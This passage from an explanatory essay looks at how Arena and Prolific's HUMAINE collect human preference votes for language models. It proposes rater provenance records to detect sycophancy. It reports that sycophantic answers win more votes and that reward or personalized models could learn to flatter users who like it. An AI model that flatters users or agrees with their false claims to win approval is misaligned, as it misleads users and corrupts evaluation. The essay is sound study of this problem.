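A ranking can be fragile even if every voter is honest. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for the votes whose removal would change the order most. Removing 0.003 percent of the votes, or one or two in 50,000, was enough to change Arena's top model. This is a worst case that arises when the leading models have nearly equal scores. Rankings from MT-bench, which uses expert raters and carefully constructed prompts, were harder to change. The method also identifies the deciding votes, so people can read those conversations, but they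 can't learn from a vote alone whether the voter knew the facts.

Arena's rankings also barely changed when *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) corrected for comparisons between related models, such as two versions from the same family.

### Arena's present rules

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model joins the leaderboard. A score from private testing is preliminary until enough new votes arrive after the model's release. Arena also publishes a list of retired models. Companies may still test several variants privately and withdraw them, and Arena shares those results only with the company.

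Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists other repairs, none of which concerns whether the user was right. Since 2025 the site has removed votes from people with statistically abnormal voting patterns and thinned out repeated prompts, which cut about 10 percent of all votes. It also gives less weight to pairings that appear often. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from a new kind of comparison inserted into ordinary chats, and found two biases in those votes. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the earlier replies in the conversation. Arena could correct for both because it had recorded each answer's position and which company's model wrote it.

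Arena once let people vote on videos made from other people's prompts, and its video leaderboards included a separate ranking based only on prompt authors' votes. In March 2026 it restricted voting to authors and dropped the separate ranking, which removed a useful comparison. Videos are a poor test of sycophancy, but the same comparison for text would have helped to test whether authors prefer responses that agree with them.

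### HUMAINE: recording who the raters are

The recruitment site Prolific designed HUMAINE to address some of these problems. Participants choose a topic and send each message to two unnamed models at once, for at least three turns. They then compare the models on four dimensions (task performance, communication style, fluidity, and trust and ethics) and pick an overall winner or declare a tie. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* covers 51 models and 23,707 people in the United States and Britain, with data up to June 2026. The company recruits people from a range of demographic groups and records details such as age, ethnicity and political affiliation.

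Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, analysed an earlier run with 28 models. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. Rank also varied by dimension, with Grok 3 second for task performance and eighth for communication style.

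Raters declared a tie on trust, ethics and safety in 65 percent of comparisons but an overall tie in only 10 percent, so they often chose a winner without seeing a difference in trustworthiness. Petrova and colleagues suggest that ordinary conversations rarely test trustworthiness.

By June 2026, Prolific had concluded that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain about 1 percent of the variation in how individuals judge. Yet some models rank three or four places higher in one country than in the other. Both can be true because a slight bias in each person's choices adds up over thousands of votes, and models in the middle of the ranking have nearly equal scores.

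In about 17 percent of decisive votes, the rater preferred the losing model on at least one dimension. A win rate counts these votes the same as any others, but these raters were slightly less keen to use the winner again than those who preferred it on every dimension (4.27 versus 4.52 out of 5).

Prolific also used a language model to score answers for sycophancy. An answer that was one standard deviation more sycophantic than its rival had 1.33 times the odds of winning, or a 57 percent chance in an otherwise even contest. After Prolific adjusted for each model's general strength, the figure fell to 1.12, or about 53 percent. The drop suggests that some models that win for other reasons are also more sycophantic. Prolific attributes it to weak models that happen to be sycophantic, which seems backwards because weak models lose more often and would make sycophancy look less successful.

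Removing the effects of flattery, length and unfounded confidence barely changed the ranking (the correlation with the original was 0.99). But Prolific points out that a leaderboard shows only relative positions, so it would not show if rewarding flattery had made every model more agreeable. A reward model trained on the votes could still learn to favour flattery.

HUMAINE records more about its raters than Arena does, but its participants, like Arena's, judge replies to their own messages. HUMAINE's published analyses don't separate cases where the user was right from those where the user was wrong, so some of the rewarded "sycophancy" may be warranted agreement.

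### A provenance record, field by field

A record built to detect sycophancy would cover the claim and the checking as well as the rater. The table lists twelve fields.

| Field | What to store | Sycophancy problem it helps detect |
|---|---|---|
| Rater | A code that stays the same across judgments but is not a name | A few people who repeatedly reward agreement and supply much of the data |
| Relation to the prompt's author | Whether the rater wrote the prompt | Authors who favour answers that take their side |
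| Expertise | Relevant training or work, preferably confirmed by a short test | Raters who share the user's mistake because they don't know the subject |
| Instruction version | The exact wording the rater saw | A change of wording that increased votes for agreement |
| Claim type and validity | Factual, contested or personal; if factual, true, false or unknown; who decided | Votes for agreeing with false claims, which warranted agreement can hide in a total |
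| Sources checked | The pages opened and the passage that settled the matter | False answers that won because nobody looked up the facts |
| Time | The date, and the minutes spent reading and checking | Quick choices based on tone, and standards that shift over the months |
| Tools | Search, test software or AI help | Raters who followed a persuasive but mistaken AI adviser |
| Confidence | A number from 0 to 100 | Guesses that tone may have decided, and misconceptions that raters firmly hold |
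| Reason | A sentence or two that names the deciding passage | Choices that rest on warmth or support instead of accuracy |
| Source of each answer | The model, its version and settings, and the answer's position on screen | Flattering answers that won because a stronger model wrote them |
| Later edits | The original judgment, what changed, who changed it and why | Corrections to the rater's choice that themselves favour agreement |

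Software can automatically record the rater's code, the instruction version, the time and the source of each answer. The time matters because raters' standards rise, as the title of *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* suggests, so an old win may not mean the same as a new one. Claim validity and supporting sources take more work to record because a person has to find the evidence, but these are the fields that distinguish a sycophantic vote from a vote for a correct answer.

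Comparing fields helps because stated reasons can mislead and a rater can open a page without reading it. If a rater marks a false claim as true with 95 percent confidence after spending eight seconds and opening no sources, the problem is probably a misconception or carelessness. If the rater marks the claim as false but still prefers the answer that accepts it, the reason field may show whether the rater chose that answer for its tone or for something else.

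### Slices, weights and models of raters

The simplest way to use the records is to report results by slice, such as false claims judged by independent raters. A company should give the number of votes and margin of error with each rate, and choose its main slices before it sees the results. If it tests 20 slices in which nothing unusual is happening, the usual 5 percent significance threshold will still flag at least one about 64 percent of the time, assuming the tests are independent.

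Reweighting combines the slices into a total that reflects a chosen mix. In the invented example, if false claims get a weight of w and the checked rate applies to them, the agreeable model's total is:

adjusted win rate = (1 − w) × 60% + w × 30%

With w at 20 percent, the false claims' share of the votes, the agreeable model's overall win rate is 54 percent. If only 5 percent of real conversations contained a false claim, using that share as w would raise the rate to 58.5 percent. A company might instead give false claims half the total weight because mistakes about them do more harm, which would lower the rate to 45 percent. The agreeable model leads when w is below one third. Petrova and colleagues use the same principle to match their results to the census, but census data cannot determine how much a false claim should count.

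Statistical models can also estimate how groups or individual raters differ. In HUMAINE, a model's score for a given rater is its general score plus adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. Partial pooling pulls the estimates for small groups towards the overall result, so that a few unusual votes don't look like a large difference between groups. Suppose the agreeable model wins 60 percent of votes overall, and the method adds 40 votes at that rate to each group's own. A group that gives the model 8 of 10 votes gets an estimate of (8 + 24) / 50, or 64 percent. A group that gives it 320 of 400 votes gets (320 + 24) / 440, or about 78 percent.

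Movva and colleagues applied this idea to individuals. With a few examples from each rater in Community Alignment, they estimated how much that person cared about particular features and improved their predictions of the person's other choices. Such a model could learn which users like flattery and give them more of it. With their method, a developer can reduce that risk by limiting the personal weights to chosen features, such as paragraphs or bullet points.

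Other recorded fields, such as response time, can indicate how strongly a rater preferred an answer. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) treats a fast choice as a sign of a strong preference. It compares times only within similar groups, such as one rater's own judgments, because some people are quicker than others. In tests with simulated raters, the method matched ordinary Bradley–Terry training with 61 to 83 percent of the data. Speed could mislead for factual claims, though, because a rater who likes the agreeing answer may choose it in seconds, while one who looks up the claim takes minutes. The method could then treat the unchecked choice as the stronger preference.

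### Judgments that an AI produced

A record of the tools each rater used should separate permitted AI help from judgments secretly copied from a chatbot. If ten raters paste the same pair of responses into the same model and copy its answer, the dataset may record the model's output as ten human opinions.

How often raters use AI to write their responses depends heavily on the platform they are recruited from. In surveys of 250 people in total, Xu and Malkin (2026) found in *A Penny for Your Prompts* that the share of responses written with AI help ranged from under 10 percent on Prolific to over 80 percent on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Asking people not to use AI and disabling copy and paste reduced AI use but did not necessarily improve the data. They recommend recording keystrokes, since pasted text leaves a different trace from typing.

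*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from online workers. Of these, 44 had noticed AI-generated answers, most often because of the writing style. Only 5 of the 44 had used detection software, and no detector is reliable in every case. AI-generated preference votes are harder to detect than written answers because a click has no writing style.

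*Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) used a stricter protocol that prohibited AI, blocked automated browser agents, flagged participants who selected and copied text from an item, and excluded the flagged judgments. For fact-checking, that exclusion could remove careful work, because a conscientious rater may copy a claim into a search engine. A company could build search into the rating page and record its use, so that raters don't need to copy text elsewhere. It could also keep flagged judgments separate until someone has reviewed them.

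### Objections to keeping such records

Detailed records threaten raters' privacy. Age, country, ethnicity, occupation and a list of web pages may identify a person even without a name, and keystroke logs are a form of workplace surveillance. Arena uses software to remove personal and sensitive data before it shares conversations. A company can also store broad age bands, delete raw keystrokes after checking them and publish data only for groups above a minimum size. These steps reduce the risk but make outside audits harder. Raters who depend on the work may also not feel free to refuse the data collection.

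Cost is also a serious objection. Xu, Santosh and Plank want datasets to include every rater's judgment, but they concede that preserving these differences takes more money and computing. A company could fill in the cheap fields for every vote and collect the full record only for mixed pairs, where one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them, plus a random sample of everything else. The random sample matters because whoever picks out the mixed pairs will miss some.

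Detailed slices also leave few votes for each pair of models. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) analysed 15 models from HUMAINE, and the smallest ethnic group had cast 1,392 votes. Spread evenly over the 105 possible pairs, that is about 13 votes per pair, with a margin of error of roughly 27 percentage points either way. Partial pooling helps, but it assumes that the group resembles everyone else until the data show otherwise. If the group is different, the estimate will understate the difference, so it is better to collect more votes for an important slice.

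The designer's discretion over the weights is harder to remove. In the invented example, a designer can favor the candid model by giving false claims a weight of 40 percent, or favor the other model by giving them 5 percent. A company can limit this by fixing the weights before the votes come in and publishing them with the raw rate and the slice rates, so that readers can try other weights. A raw win rate is also weighted, because each kind of prompt counts according to how often visitors happened to submit it.

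Finally, the records may be wrong. Suppose a grader in the invented example mislabels 10 percent of the prompts that contain a false claim and 10 percent of those that don't. It would correctly mark 180 of the 200 false claims, but it would also mark 80 of the other 800 prompts as false. Nearly a third of the prompts in the "false claim" slice would contain no false claim, and a model could lose credit for agreeing with users who were right. A second person with access to sources should check a random sample of labels, and the record should include both verdicts.

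A complete record of a judgment lets someone else find a mistake in it and see which other judgments may share that mistake. It doesn't guarantee that the judgment is correct, since an expert rater can open two sources, take ten minutes and still get the answer wrong.

Provenance records have also not been shown to lead to better assistants. None of the studies described here reports that training on them reduced sycophancy. A direct test would be to train two reward models on the same comparisons, one using only the winners and the other giving more weight to checked judgments of factual claims. Researchers would then train an assistant with each reward model and count how often it accepts users' false claims and how often it rejects true ones. A third reward model, trained with the comparисons' weights randomly shuffled, would show whether any improvement came from the records or from weighting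 the data unevenly.
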